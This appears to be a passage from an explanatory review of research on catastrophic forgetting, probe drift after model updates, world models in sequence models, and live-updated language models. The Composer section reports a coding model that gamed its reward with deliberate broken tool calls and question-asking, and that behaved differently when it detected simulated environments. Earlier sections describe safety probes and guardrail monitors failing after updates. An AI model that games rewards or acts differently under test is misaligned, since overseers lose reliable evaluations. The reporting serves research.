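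Δφᵢ = −η (Σⱼ γⱼ Σᵢⱼ − βᵢ) w

where η is the step size. The alignment γⱼ = w·φⱼ is how strongly the readout relies on feature j, Σᵢⱼ (with two subscripts) is how often and how strongly features i and j occur together, and the contribution βᵢ is how well feature i predicts the correct answer. The bracket compares what the network currently predicts when feature i is present with what it should predict.

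Suppose only one feature is active, always at strength 1, and the readout currently gives it 0.5. If the right answer is 1, the bracket is −0.5 and the vector moves a little towards w. If the right answer is −1, the bracket is 1.5 and the vector moves three times as far in the opposite direction. If the feature never occurs in task B, every term in the bracket is zero and the vector doesn't move.

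In this analysis, a network therefore forgets least when two tasks use entirely different features, and most when they share features whose contributions to the two tasks conflict. The rewired door is an example of the worst case, because the green light that used to mean "go" now means "stop". Correcting a false rule may thus disturb the features that other, still valid rules depend on.

Masip and colleagues tested the analysis by training a network with 80 features and 20 dimensions on five artificial tasks in a row. They varied how many features the tasks shared and whether those features contributed to each task in the same way, then measured how much of its original performance on earlier tasks the network lost. With no shared features, the loss was close to zero. With all features shared, it was 21% when the contributions agreed, 33% when they were opposed, and 36% when they were unrelated,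 so the worst case differed slightly from the predicted one. Training on a task that uses a feature, even in the opposite sense, tends to keep its vector in use, while nothing maintains a feature that is present but irrelevant.

Much of the loss came from misalignment between the features and their readouts. In the condition where the contributions agreed, a linear probe recovered almost all of the 21% loss. The vectors had grown by more than 40%, so the old readouts, fitted to shorter vectors, no longer measured their strength correctly. When half the features were shared and the contributions were unrelated, performance fell by 26% but probe accuracy fell by only 12%. When the contributions were opposed, however, probe accuracy still fell by 16%, even though the features had gained length and capacity. Masip and colleagues suggest that the old arrangement had let errors from overlapping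 features cancel out, and the new one did not. So a feature's capacity doesn't fully determine whether a readout can recover it.

Three other conditions make forgetting worse:

- Weight decay, a common training aid that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, removes the protection that unused features otherwise have. If each step shrinks a vector by 0.01% and nothing pushes back, 37% of its length is left after 10,000 steps.
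- Several readouts leave a vector fewer directions in which it escapes pressure. A single readout in a 20-dimensional space leaves 19 dimensions at right angles to it, whereas 20 readouts may leave none. When Masip and colleagues added readouts to tasks with shared features, the features lost more capacity and the network forgot more.
- Depth spreads each feature's representation over several layers of weights. In a one-layer network every feature has weights of its own, but any further layers handle all features, so training on task B can move the vectors of features that never occur in it. Deeper toy networks lost nearly all feature capacity when tasks shared features, and forgot somewhat even when tasks shared none.

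Masip and colleagues tested only linear layers, which isolates the effect of depth but leaves out most of what makes a real deep network powerful. They present their explanation of depth's effect as a conjecture that agrees with the experiments.

### How a crosscoder follows features

In a real network the features are unknown. Researchers usually look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of candidate features, only a few of which may be active at a time. This restriction pushes each candidate towards a single concept. But a sparse autoencoder trained before an update and another trained afterwards may produce different lists, and feature 40 in the first need not correspond to feature 40 in the second.

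A crosscoder learns one list for all versions. The engineer saves a copy of the network after each task, freezes the copies, runs the same inputs through all of them and records the activations aᵐ(x) of each version m at a chosen layer. An encoder combines these recordings into a single set of feature activations fᵢ(x). For each version, a separate decoder then tries to rebuild that version's activations from the shared set, using a vector dᵢᵐ for each feature. Training adjusts the encoder and decoders to reduce

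Σₘ ‖aᵐ(x) − âᵐ(x)‖ + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) Σₘ ‖dᵢᵐ‖

where âᵐ is the rebuilt version of aᵐ. The first part is the rebuilding error. The second charges for every active feature in proportion to the length of its decoder vectors, and λ sets the price. If a version of the network has no use for a feature, the cheapest solution is to give the feature a vector of length zero in that version.

The decoder vectors are then estimates of φᵢ at each stage. If the vector for "green light" has length 1.0 in the first version and 0.4 in the fifth, the feature has faded by 60%. If the length is unchanged but the cosine between the two vectors is 0.5, the feature has rotated by 60 degrees.

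### A vision network that learned five tasks in a row

Masip and colleagues applied this method to a small Vision Transformer with six layers and 128 dimensions. A Vision Transformer divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, split into five tasks of two classes each: dogs and trucks, cats and cars, horses and birds, frogs and deer, and aeroplanes and ships. Each task had its own output layer, and they trained without replay or weight decay. They repeated the experiment with four random seeds.

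After the last task, they trained crosscoders on three of the six layers. Each crosscoder had 192 features, of which at most six could be active at a time. For each task, they picked the five features with the highest importance (contribution multiplied by alignment) and tracked them through all five versions.

Accuracy on each task fell as the network learned later ones. In the final layer, the overlap between important features stayed fairly stable. Their vectors typically grew while the network learned a task and shrank afterwards, except after the second task, when they grew. Recognizing cats and cars probably relies on many of the same features as recognizing dogs and trucks, and these features did contribute similarly to both tasks.

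Masip and colleagues tested whether misalignment was responsible by building a new output layer for each old task from the current feature vectors, weighted by their original importance. If the features had only moved, the new layer should have restored the accuracy. It did for the first task but barely helped with the others, so the researchers concluded that fading was the main cause. This evidence is suggestive at best, because an output layer built by hand from a few estimated vectors is probably worse than one trained afresh on the old images, and its failure doesn't show that the information was lost.

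The cause of forgetting also depended on the setup. When a single output layer had to choose among all the classes seen so far, the vectors shrank less and overlap seemed to matter more. Training on new classes in this setup also pushes features away from the readouts for old ones, because an old class such as "dog" is now always a wrong answer. With the usual classification loss, the push is strong only while the network gives "dog" a noticeable probability.

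Earlier layers gained capacity as training went on, whereas previous studies had found them largely stable. One feature, for flat ground, mattered to the first task but had faded from the last layer by the fifth task. A similar feature was still important in a middle layer, so an engineer who looked only at the last layer would have underestimated what the network still represented.

Tracing the features also shows what the network used to tell dogs from trucks, which accuracy scores don't show. The most important feature seems to respond to the background of the picture, and others respond to asphalt or grass. The network had apparently learned in part where dogs and trucks tend to appear, so a loss of accuracy on this task could mean that it has lost a shortcut, which some people might even welcome.

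All this assumes that features are single directions and remain so during training. Researchers have found exceptions, such as a representation of the days of the week that needs more than one dimension. Masip and colleagues also warn that sparse autoencoders can find different features when retrained with another random seed, and they have not yet tested how much this affects their results. The crosscoder computes a single activation for each feature from all versions together, so it cannot directly show that a feature responds to an image in one version but not in another. This weakens the finding that old features stayed active on new images.

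A crosscoder covers only the versions of the network it was trained on, so an engineer has to train it further or replace it after every update. Masip and colleagues propose training a sparse autoencoder alongside the network so people can track features as they change and protect the important ones. *SAE-FD* (2026) already uses sparse-autoencoder features to limit forgetting in language models.

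### Facts a language model can recover

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer stronger evidence that a network can fail to produce knowledge it still has. They trained a language model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, until it could recall every fact, and then trained it only on biographies of new people. If the new biographies resembled both old sets, recall of both declined slowly. If they resembled only set B, recall of set A collapsed quickly, then partly returned even though none of its facts appeared in the training data again, and later declined slowly for good. Erased facts could not have returned without being taught again, so most of set A's facts must have survived the collapse.

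Palit and colleagues explain this with a simple memory model that links each person to an answer. The internal representations of all the people have a component in common, whose strength they call α. When the answers to the new facts all lie in one half of the vocabulary, the errors on these facts push in a common direction, and through the shared component they move every old representation h the same way:

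dh/dt = −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. Suppose the correct town for an old fact scores 3, other answers in its half of the vocabulary score at most 1, and the best answer in the other half scores 0. A shift that adds 5 to the other half makes the model give a wrong answer, by 5 to 3. The correct town still ranks first in its own half, so the fact is hidden but intact.

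Recall returns because of normalisation, a step in which the network rescales its activations to a fixed length. As the common shift grows, the rescaling shrinks the differences between facts. This does no harm while the model's answers about the new people are still wrong, but once it has learned the new facts, the shift obscures them too, so further training reverses it. Meanwhile, smaller changes to individual facts build up and cause the slow, lasting decline.

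The common shift resembles readout misalignment, and the slow decline is closer to a loss of capacity, although Palit and colleagues measured the representations of whole facts, not separate features. They also intervened, which makes their evidence stronger than a correlation. When they subtracted the common shift in the model trained on biographies, the collapse disappeared. In an ordinary pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts. It is still unclear how often everyday training data produces such a clean shift. In the pretrained model, recall came back without help only when the names of the new people gave no clue to the answers.

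*Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) makes much broader claims but is less reliable. It reports on twenty models, including ten closed ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which supposedly lost 28 to 46 percentage points on coding after training on mathematics and then medicine. But the paper describes access to the closed models through frozen snapshots, which cannot forget, and it doesn't explain how they were trained between the tests. The results for open models also raise doubts, since Llama 4 Scout has the same coding score, 35.1%, after mathematics alone and after both subjects.

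Even with sound data, the study's main measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), would reveal little about features. CKA compares the overall pattern of a layer's activations before and after training. In Masip and colleagues' toy network, CKA stayed high while performance fell by 21%, because the features had changed in length but hardly at all in direction. The claim that middle layers suffer most deserves little weight until someone else confirms it.

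### When an old probe stops working

A probe is a readout outside the network, so updating the network does not change it. If an update rotates a feature, the later layers may adapt, but the probe can fail even though the network still represents and uses the feature.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that such failures were common in two language models. He trained linear probes for four properties, including harmful requests and private data, and applied them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. He scored them by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. After finetuning, 43% to 54% of the probes lost at least 0.05 AUC, depending on the finetuning method. After quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision, only about 2% did. When Duan trained new probes in 42 of the cases, they typically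 recovered 98% of the lost AUC, so the information had mostly survived.

He also repaired old probes without new labels by running the same texts through both versions of the model and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. All 111 failing probes that he treated this way met his standard for repair, but the standard was lenient because a probe only had to regain half of its lost AUC or score above 0.70.

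*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports faster decay, with probe accuracy close to chance after 1,500 further training steps. Rotating the activations back undid only about half of the drift, and undoing all of it also required stretching or skewing them. This is consistent with updates changing both the directions and the lengths of feature vectors.

But rotation doesn't always ruin a probe. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them to chat and reasoning models built from those bases. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC on the main test changed by no more than 0.027. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation between the two groups, more than the 82% to 86%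 predicted from the cosine of the angle. A probe only registers movement along its own direction, and part of the rotation was probably in other directions. Some of this robustness may be superficial, because the probes may partly detect alarming words, which stay the same whatever happens inside the model. On a second set of prompts, one probe beat a classifier that saw only the text by just 0.03 of AUC.

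A probe can also fail in use after an update even though it ranks prompts about as well as before. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model. In the worst case, the share flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while no probe's AUC in the main comparison changed by more than 0.0058. An engineer who checks only the AUC would miss this failure, because an update that adds the same amount to every score can push many harmless prompts over the threshold without changing the order of the scores.

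When a probe fails after an update, the most informative check is to train a new one on the updated network. If the new probe works, the knowledge has probably moved, though the new probe still needs its own causal test. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes a case in which new probes also failed, and attributes this to a real loss of information. A linear probe may also fail because the network now represents the knowledge nonlinearly.

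## Finding a world model inside a trained sequence model

A sequence model learns to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next word of a text or the next move of a game. The sequence need not describe the world that produced it, so the network might model that world or merely pick up regularities in the sequence. Researchers have studied this in small worlds they know completely, so they can check what they read from the network against the world itself. Most of the readings below come from a network whose weights stayed fixed, and none of the studies tests whether a reading still holds after a weight update.

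### A board game learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Because a disc can change colour many times, a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on move lists from 20 million games of random legal moves. The network, known as Othello-GPT, never saw the board or the rules.

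After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy on data that excluded all games starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes on the activations to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong. Nonlinear probes got as few as 1.7% wrong, but a more powerful probe might be working out the board itself. To check this, Li and colleagues applied the same kind of probe to an untrained network, where it got about 25% wrong, so the much lower error on the trained network must come mostly from what that network had learned.

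Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. Suppose the activations along some direction are +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc then gives +1 when black is about to move and −1 on the next turn, although the disc hasn't changed. Over a whole game these values average about zero, so a linear probe for "black" finds almost nothing, while a nonlinear probe can combine the value with whose turn it is. When Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares as mine, yours or empty, linear probe accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. Only the labels had changed, so a probe may fail just because the researcher chose the wrong ones.

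### Testing whether the network uses the board

A probe may read something that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues edited the activations mid-game. They chose one square, changed the activations until the probe's output for it switched to the other colour, and let the network finish its prediction. They then compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's N most likely moves and counted every wrong or missing one. Measured against the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

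Li and colleagues repeated the test on boards that no legal game can reach, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is stronger evidence because the network can't have seen these positions in training, so it must be applying something like the rules to the board it represents.

These edits took several rounds of adjustment in each of five layers, because later layers tend to restore the original colour from the earlier moves. With the mine/yours coding, Nanda and colleagues made the same edits by adding a single vector at each layer, which left 0.10 errors. They also erased discs by adding the vector for "empty", which reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

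But the board representation doesn't explain everything Othello-GPT does. From about the middle of the game, the network often had all the legal moves right before the layer where the full board became readable. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions in these endgames, with only 0.112 errors on average, so the network probably uses more than one mechanism. An intervention can show that a representation affects the predictions, but it can't rule out other mechanisms.

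The board is also only the state of the game. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as ideally a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves structure. If a move turns one board into another, it should turn the representation of the first board into that of the second. Othello-GPT does represent which discs the latest move flipped, but it has only eight layers for up to 60 moves, so it cannot update the board one move at a time. It presumably works out each position from the whole list of moves, in which case it has no separate transition function to read.

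### A taxi model with an implausible map

Correct predictions are weak evidence of a world model if many different states allow the same next step. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes an illegal move only when it picks a full column. On a board with 1,000 rows, its choice is legal in more than 99% of positions.

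They therefore tested longer continuations, using transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. Each route lists an origin, a destination and a series of turns such as "north, east, south-west", on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks. All three predicted a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

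Two measures compare the model's continuations with those that the map allows:

- Compression uses two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both, so the model should accept the same ones, where accepting means giving every turn a probability above 1%. A score of 1 means that it always does.
- Distinction uses routes to different places. Some continuations are legal after one route but not after the other, and the score shows how many of these differences the model picks up.

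The random-walk model scored 1.00 on distinction but only 0.50 on compression. The other two scored 0.10 or less on compression and at most 0.24 on distinction.

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map that each model's routes implied. They generated routes for 6,400 pairs of places and added a street wherever a route needed one. Even the random-walk model's map included streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. To test whether random errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's own error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

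The weakness showed when the models had to take detours. When random legal turns replaced 1% of the shortest-route model's choices, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. The random-walk model still produced 74% valid routes even when random turns replaced three quarters of its choices.

Vafa and colleagues applied the same measures to two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games did well on both compression and distinction, which supports the earlier findings, but the version trained on championship games did poorly. In both Othello and navigation, networks learned more of the structure from random behaviour than from skilled behaviour, probably because skilled players and drivers leave much of the world unexplored. There was also more random data, with 91 million random walks against 2.9 million shortest routes, so quantity may explain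 some of the difference.

### A map that the routes did not reveal

A model can produce a bad route because its map is wrong or because it loses its place on a good map, and the reconstruction doesn't show which. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk model and found a good map. They averaged the activations at each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave one vector per intersection. They then compared new activations with these averages and identified the current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

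To test whether the model uses these vectors, they chose two intersections that were each one turn away from the destination, but in different directions. While the model was at the first intersection, they subtracted that intersection's vector and added the second's. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the turn that would have been right at the second intersection. It never chose that turn without the edit, and it did so in 8% of cases when they used a random intersection's vector instead, so the effect depends on the particular vector and not just on disturbing the network.

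Beckmann and colleagues also read part of the transition function, which the probes for the Othello board did not. They inserted the vector for an intersection, gave the model a legal turn and measured which intersection's vector grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of the streets tested and in the top five for 93.3%. The model therefore represents the streets as well as the intersections they connect, though the method recovered the streets less completely.

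The routes implied such a strange map because the model sometimes confused one intersection with another. It fits 4,516 intersection vectors mostly into 244 dimensions, so they overlap. When the signal for the true position weakens, the vector for another intersection can become the strongest, and the model may then make a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at its true position. This happened mainly late in long rides when the destination was still far away, which is rare in training. Random errors added to correct routes don't reproduce this pattern, which may be why Vafa and colleagues' comparison seemed to rule out a sound map.

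The explanation is incomplete. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position after every turn, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, but the compression score only from 0.52 to 0.69. In the largest group of illegal turns (29% of the total), the strongest wrong vector barely overlapped with the right one, so interference between similar vectors explains these errors less well.

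Getting the taxi to its destination takes more than a good map. The model also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a representation of the direction to the destination. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

Their reply does not change the verdict on the other two models. The table's first two columns of results come from Vafa and colleagues, and the last two come from Beckmann and colleagues.

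| Training routes | Compression score | Valid routes with 10% random detours | Intersections identified reliably | Streets recovered by a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 8% | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 3% | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% | 89.2% |

Vafa and colleagues' own probes had found the current intersection in more than 90% of examples for all three models. The two methods differ, and a probe that is accurate mainly at the busiest intersections can still score well when every example counts equally. The models trained on efficient routes do represent compass direction, so they seem to encode roughly which way to go without encoding most of the streets. A robot that learns only from its own efficient trips could develop the same limitation.

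### Orbits without forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied how a network generalises when it learns something new. They took their example from astronomy, where Kepler could predict the paths of planets from geometric patterns, but only Newton's laws explained those paths through forces and applied to other problems. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

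They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, using the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system. In Newton's law the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A network that had learned the masses and positions should need little data to pick this up, but its predictions were poor. In a larger experiment, the researchers searched for the formula that best matched the network's predicted forces. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One was

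F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't even include the distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities predicted the forces well and led to the correct law, so the task itself was feasible.

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello. They gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, finetuned a network on 100 labelled move lists and checked how it labelled other lists, repeating this with 100 sets of labels. If the network generalises according to the board, it should give the same label to two move lists that lead to the same board. The trained transformer scored 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and an untrained transformer scored 0.71. The trained transformer did worse than the untrained one at giving different boards different labels, scoring 0.62 against 0.84. It tended to treat boards alike if they allowed the same next moves.

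A network can represent each state separately and still group states by the next moves they allow, so this need not conflict with the evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation. Beckmann and colleagues found such grouping in the random-walk taxi model, where 91% of the intersection vectors lay closest to the average for intersections with the same legal turns. The grouping helps the model because if it confuses two such intersections, its next turn is still legal. Their result weakens the case for inferring from coarse generalisation that a model has no world model, at least for maps, but they did not study the orbit model.

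Two other papers dispute what the orbit experiment shows. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes the result to the network's design. According to the summary in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), it argues that ordinary training yields "Keplerian" models that fit curves, and that "Newtonian" models that represent forces emerge only if the design enforces suitable assumptions. The finding would then still hold, but only for ordinary transformers. Vafa and colleagues themselves mention earlier work by Lemos and colleagues, who recovered the law of gravitation from a network with Newton's laws of motion built in.

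*The Observer Effect in World Models* instead questions the practice of finetuning a network to test its knowledge of physics. According to its subtitle, "invasive adaptation corrupts latent physics", meaning that finetuning can damage the knowledge being tested. If so, poor force predictions after finetuning don't prove that the frozen network failed to represent the relevant quantities. The predictions still show how the network learns from new data, which may matter more for a system that keeps learning than what its weights held before the update.

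### What a capable agent must contain

Richens and colleagues start instead from what an agent can do. They prove that sufficiently general agents contain a world model, assuming that the environment has fixed transition probabilities, a finite number of states, and a way to get from any state to any other, and that the agent fully observes the current state. The agent must also be competent, meaning that its chance of success at every goal of up to n steps is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

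The recovered world model gives the probability of each outcome for each state and action. Suppose a warehouse door opens on 70% of attempts, and a robot has to try it ten times. We let the robot choose between two goals, to get through at most r times or to get through more than r times. The second goal is more likely to succeed when r is 6 (65%), and the first when r is 7 (62%). A perfect agent therefore switches from the second goal to the first when r rises from 6 to 7. From this switch alone we can infer that the door opens on between about 65% and 74% of attempts, and more attempts would narrow the range.

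Richens and colleagues tried a version of this method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agent learned to handle longer goals. This held even though every agent they tested failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's competence assumption. The method may therefore work more widely than the proof guarantees, though the test environment was very small.

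The theorem has a practical advantage over probes because the method needs only the agent's choices, not its activations. It works on a model whose weights are private, and an update can't leave it misaligned with the network's features, although someone has to ask all the questions again. But a recoverable model is not necessarily a readable one:

- The result is a table of probabilities. With 10,000 states and ten actions, it has a billion entries, and nothing in it states a general rule such as "doors open on green".
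- Someone has to supply the list of states. The method doesn't reveal which distinctions the agent itself makes.
- Rare events can be badly wrong. If a door jams once in 1,000 attempts, the error bound for a perfect agent with goals of 51 steps is about 0.006, six times the probability itself.
- The theorem recovers the real environment, not the agent's beliefs about it. If the robot is wrong about a door, it may fail at goals that involve the door, and the guarantee then lapses just when a manager would want to find the mistake.

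Richens and colleagues address the last problem by assuming that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own world model. The same procedure then recovers that model, including its errors. But this assumes that the agent has a world model, which the original theorem was meant to prove.

A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment. The extension strengthens the case for applying the theorem to robots, which rarely see everything relevant to their task, but it doesn't make the recovered table easier to read.

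### How far one reading goes

The random-walk taxi model is the best case so far. Researchers can read the position it represents, predict how a turn will change that position, and alter the model's next turn by editing the position. This shows that the model has a map and uses it in the situations tested, but not that anyone can correct the map. The edits to Othello-GPT and the taxi model alter activations during a single game or ride, so they change the network's representation of the current position, not what it has learned about the rules or the streets. Teaching the taxi model that a street had closed would require a different kind of edit.

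All these readings also relied on a known correct answer. Li and colleagues could compute the true board for every list of moves, and Beckmann and colleagues had the real map of Manhattan. Even with the true board, Li's linear probes failed because the labels didn't match how the network encoded it. It would be much harder to know what to look for if the network modeled its world better than people did.

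A successful reading applies to one set of weights. Nanda and colleagues could build on Li's work because they examined the same frozen network. When Beckmann and colleagues trained a narrower network on random walks, the intersections were most readable in layer 40, compared with layer 18 in the larger model. They also found that, during training, the narrower network developed a compass and learned which turns were legal before it could reliably tell individual intersections apart, so someone who examined it halfway through would have found a noticeably different world model from the final one.

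## Language models whose weights change after release

Most language models in use keep the same weights from one release to the next. When Claude seems to remember a user, it is reading notes from a separate database, according to an article in Transformer. The article also gives reasons for developers to be cautious about updating the weights after every user reaction. Hostile users could teach a model to write racist text, and even well-meaning ones would probably make it forget some of its original training. Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers adapt Gemini models with LoRA, but this is closer to occasional retraining than to learning from each day's use.

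### A coding model that changes every few hours

The software company Cursor goes further with Composer, a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code at a programmer's request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described in March 2026 how Cursor trains it on real use, a method the company first tried on its code-completion model, Tab. Each cycle has four steps:

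1. The editor records how people respond to the current version, which yields billions of tokens of data.
2. Cursor's software converts these responses into rewards.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor could release up to 33 versions in a week. Speed matters because the method works best when the model learns from its own recent behaviour. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a large batch of data.

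Cursor does much of Composer's training in simulated coding environments, but a computer is far easier to simulate than the person using it. The model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and then behaves differently, as Cursor's Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. If that also happens in pre-release tests, good scores are a weaker guide to what the new version will do for users.

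Jackson and colleagues report modest gains from live training. In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. They give no sample sizes.

Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail. For example, if a successful edit earns 1 and a failed one earns −1, trying a task with a 30% chance of success earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while a broken call in effect earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Its rate of edits would have kept falling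 if Cursor hadn't noticed the decline and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users than in a simulation, and that each attempt works like a bug report. This is plausible for cheating that annoys users or affects a metric that somebody monitors, but less reassuring for mistaken knowledge. If Composer picked up a false belief about a rarely used programming library, the rewards and test suites might not reveal it until someone relied on it.

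The release checks Cursor describes all test Composer's behaviour, and none examines what has changed inside the model. Cursor also publishes no scores for older abilities over a long run of updates, so outsiders can't tell how much Composer retains. They also don't know everything it learns from. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Cursor has not disclosed the data for the additional pretraining and finetuning of Composer 2.5, a later version with 1.04 trillion parameters.

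### Training on the user's next message

A reward tells a model how well it did, but not what it should have done instead. Users often say exactly that, and Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, try to make use of it. Their system trains the model behind OpenClaw, an agent that works on a user's own computer. After each action, a judge model looks at what happened next, such as a reply, an error message or a test result, and extracts up to two things:

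- A score. The judge votes several times for +1, −1 or 0, and the majority decides the reward.
- A hint, if the response contains a correction. "You should have checked the file first" becomes a short instruction, while "thanks, looks good" produces a score but no hint.

The system then adds the hint to the original prompt and uses the same model to recalculate the probability of each token in the old answer, and of the likely alternatives to that token. These are the probabilities the model would have assigned if it had known the hint from the start. The survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) calls this hindsight-guided on-policy distillation. "Hindsight" refers to the hint, which arrives after the answer.

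For each likely token v, training pushes the probability up or down by an amount that depends on

A(v) = w(v) × clip(log π_hint(v) − log π(v), −C, C)

Here π and π_hint are the model's probabilities without and with the hint, w(v) is the token's share of the total probability of the tokens considered, and "clip" limits values to between −C and C. Suppose the model would start a heading with a bold marker 60% of the time and with a plain word 30% of the time, and a hint against bold text changes these to 5% and 85%. The differences in log-probability are −2.48 and +1.04, which become −1 and +1 when C = 1. With only these two tokens, w is 0.67 for the bold marker and 0.33 for the plain word. Training therefore lowers the marker's probability with a strength of 0.67 and raises the plain word's with a strength of 0.33.

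The limit C matters because a hint can change some probabilities enormously. In one test with tools, answers kept getting longer during training, and half of them ended up cut off without the limit, compared with a fifth when it was used. Wang and colleagues also generate several candidate hints and choose the one that changes the model's list of likely tokens least. With a 32-billion-parameter model, hints chosen at random worked no better than scores alone.

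Wang and colleagues tested the method by having another language model play users who gave OpenClaw school mathematics problems. A student wanted homework without bold text or numbered lists, so that it wouldn't look AI-written. A teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The first message of a session never mentioned these preferences, so a first answer that fit them showed that the model had kept something from earlier sessions. A preference counted as learned after three such answers in a row. The table shows the average number of sessions this took with a 4-billion-parameter model. Mem0 and Cognee store lessons outside the weights.

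| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

The combined method was fastest when the users shared a model. When each user had a separate model, it did no better on average than the two memory systems, and for the student it took 19.2 sessions, compared with 13.4 for Mem0. Wang and colleagues suggest that shared training helps because the three goals are connected. The users also had different jobs, so their wishes never conflicted. Two students who wanted opposite styles for the same homework would be a harder test of shared weights.

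The main experiments measure how quickly the model learns a preference but don't measure how much of its earlier ability it keeps. Training on the model's own answers should limit forgetting, though *Denser ≠ Better* predicts that using the model as its own teacher increases it.

It is also unclear how much a model learns about its world this way. A world model should predict what happens after an action, but OpenClaw-RL uses the outcome only to judge and correct the action. A robot trained like this could learn to wait for red at the loading-bay door without learning to predict that the door stays shut on green. The hints, however, are ordinary sentences, so a log of them would give people a readable record of what each update was meant to teach. Someone would still have to test whether the model had learned it.

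### Blocks that change at different speeds

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, redesign the network itself. They describe an ordinary transformer as having parts that learn at two extreme speeds. Attention, the mechanism that relates the tokens of a text to one another, adapts to every new token but loses what it has learned once the text is gone. The feedforward layers hold lasting knowledge but never change after training. Behrouz and colleagues replace each feedforward layer with a chain of blocks that learn at speeds in between. Block ℓ collects its errors over Cₗ tokens and then updates its weights once:

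θₗ ← θₗ − Σ η∇L

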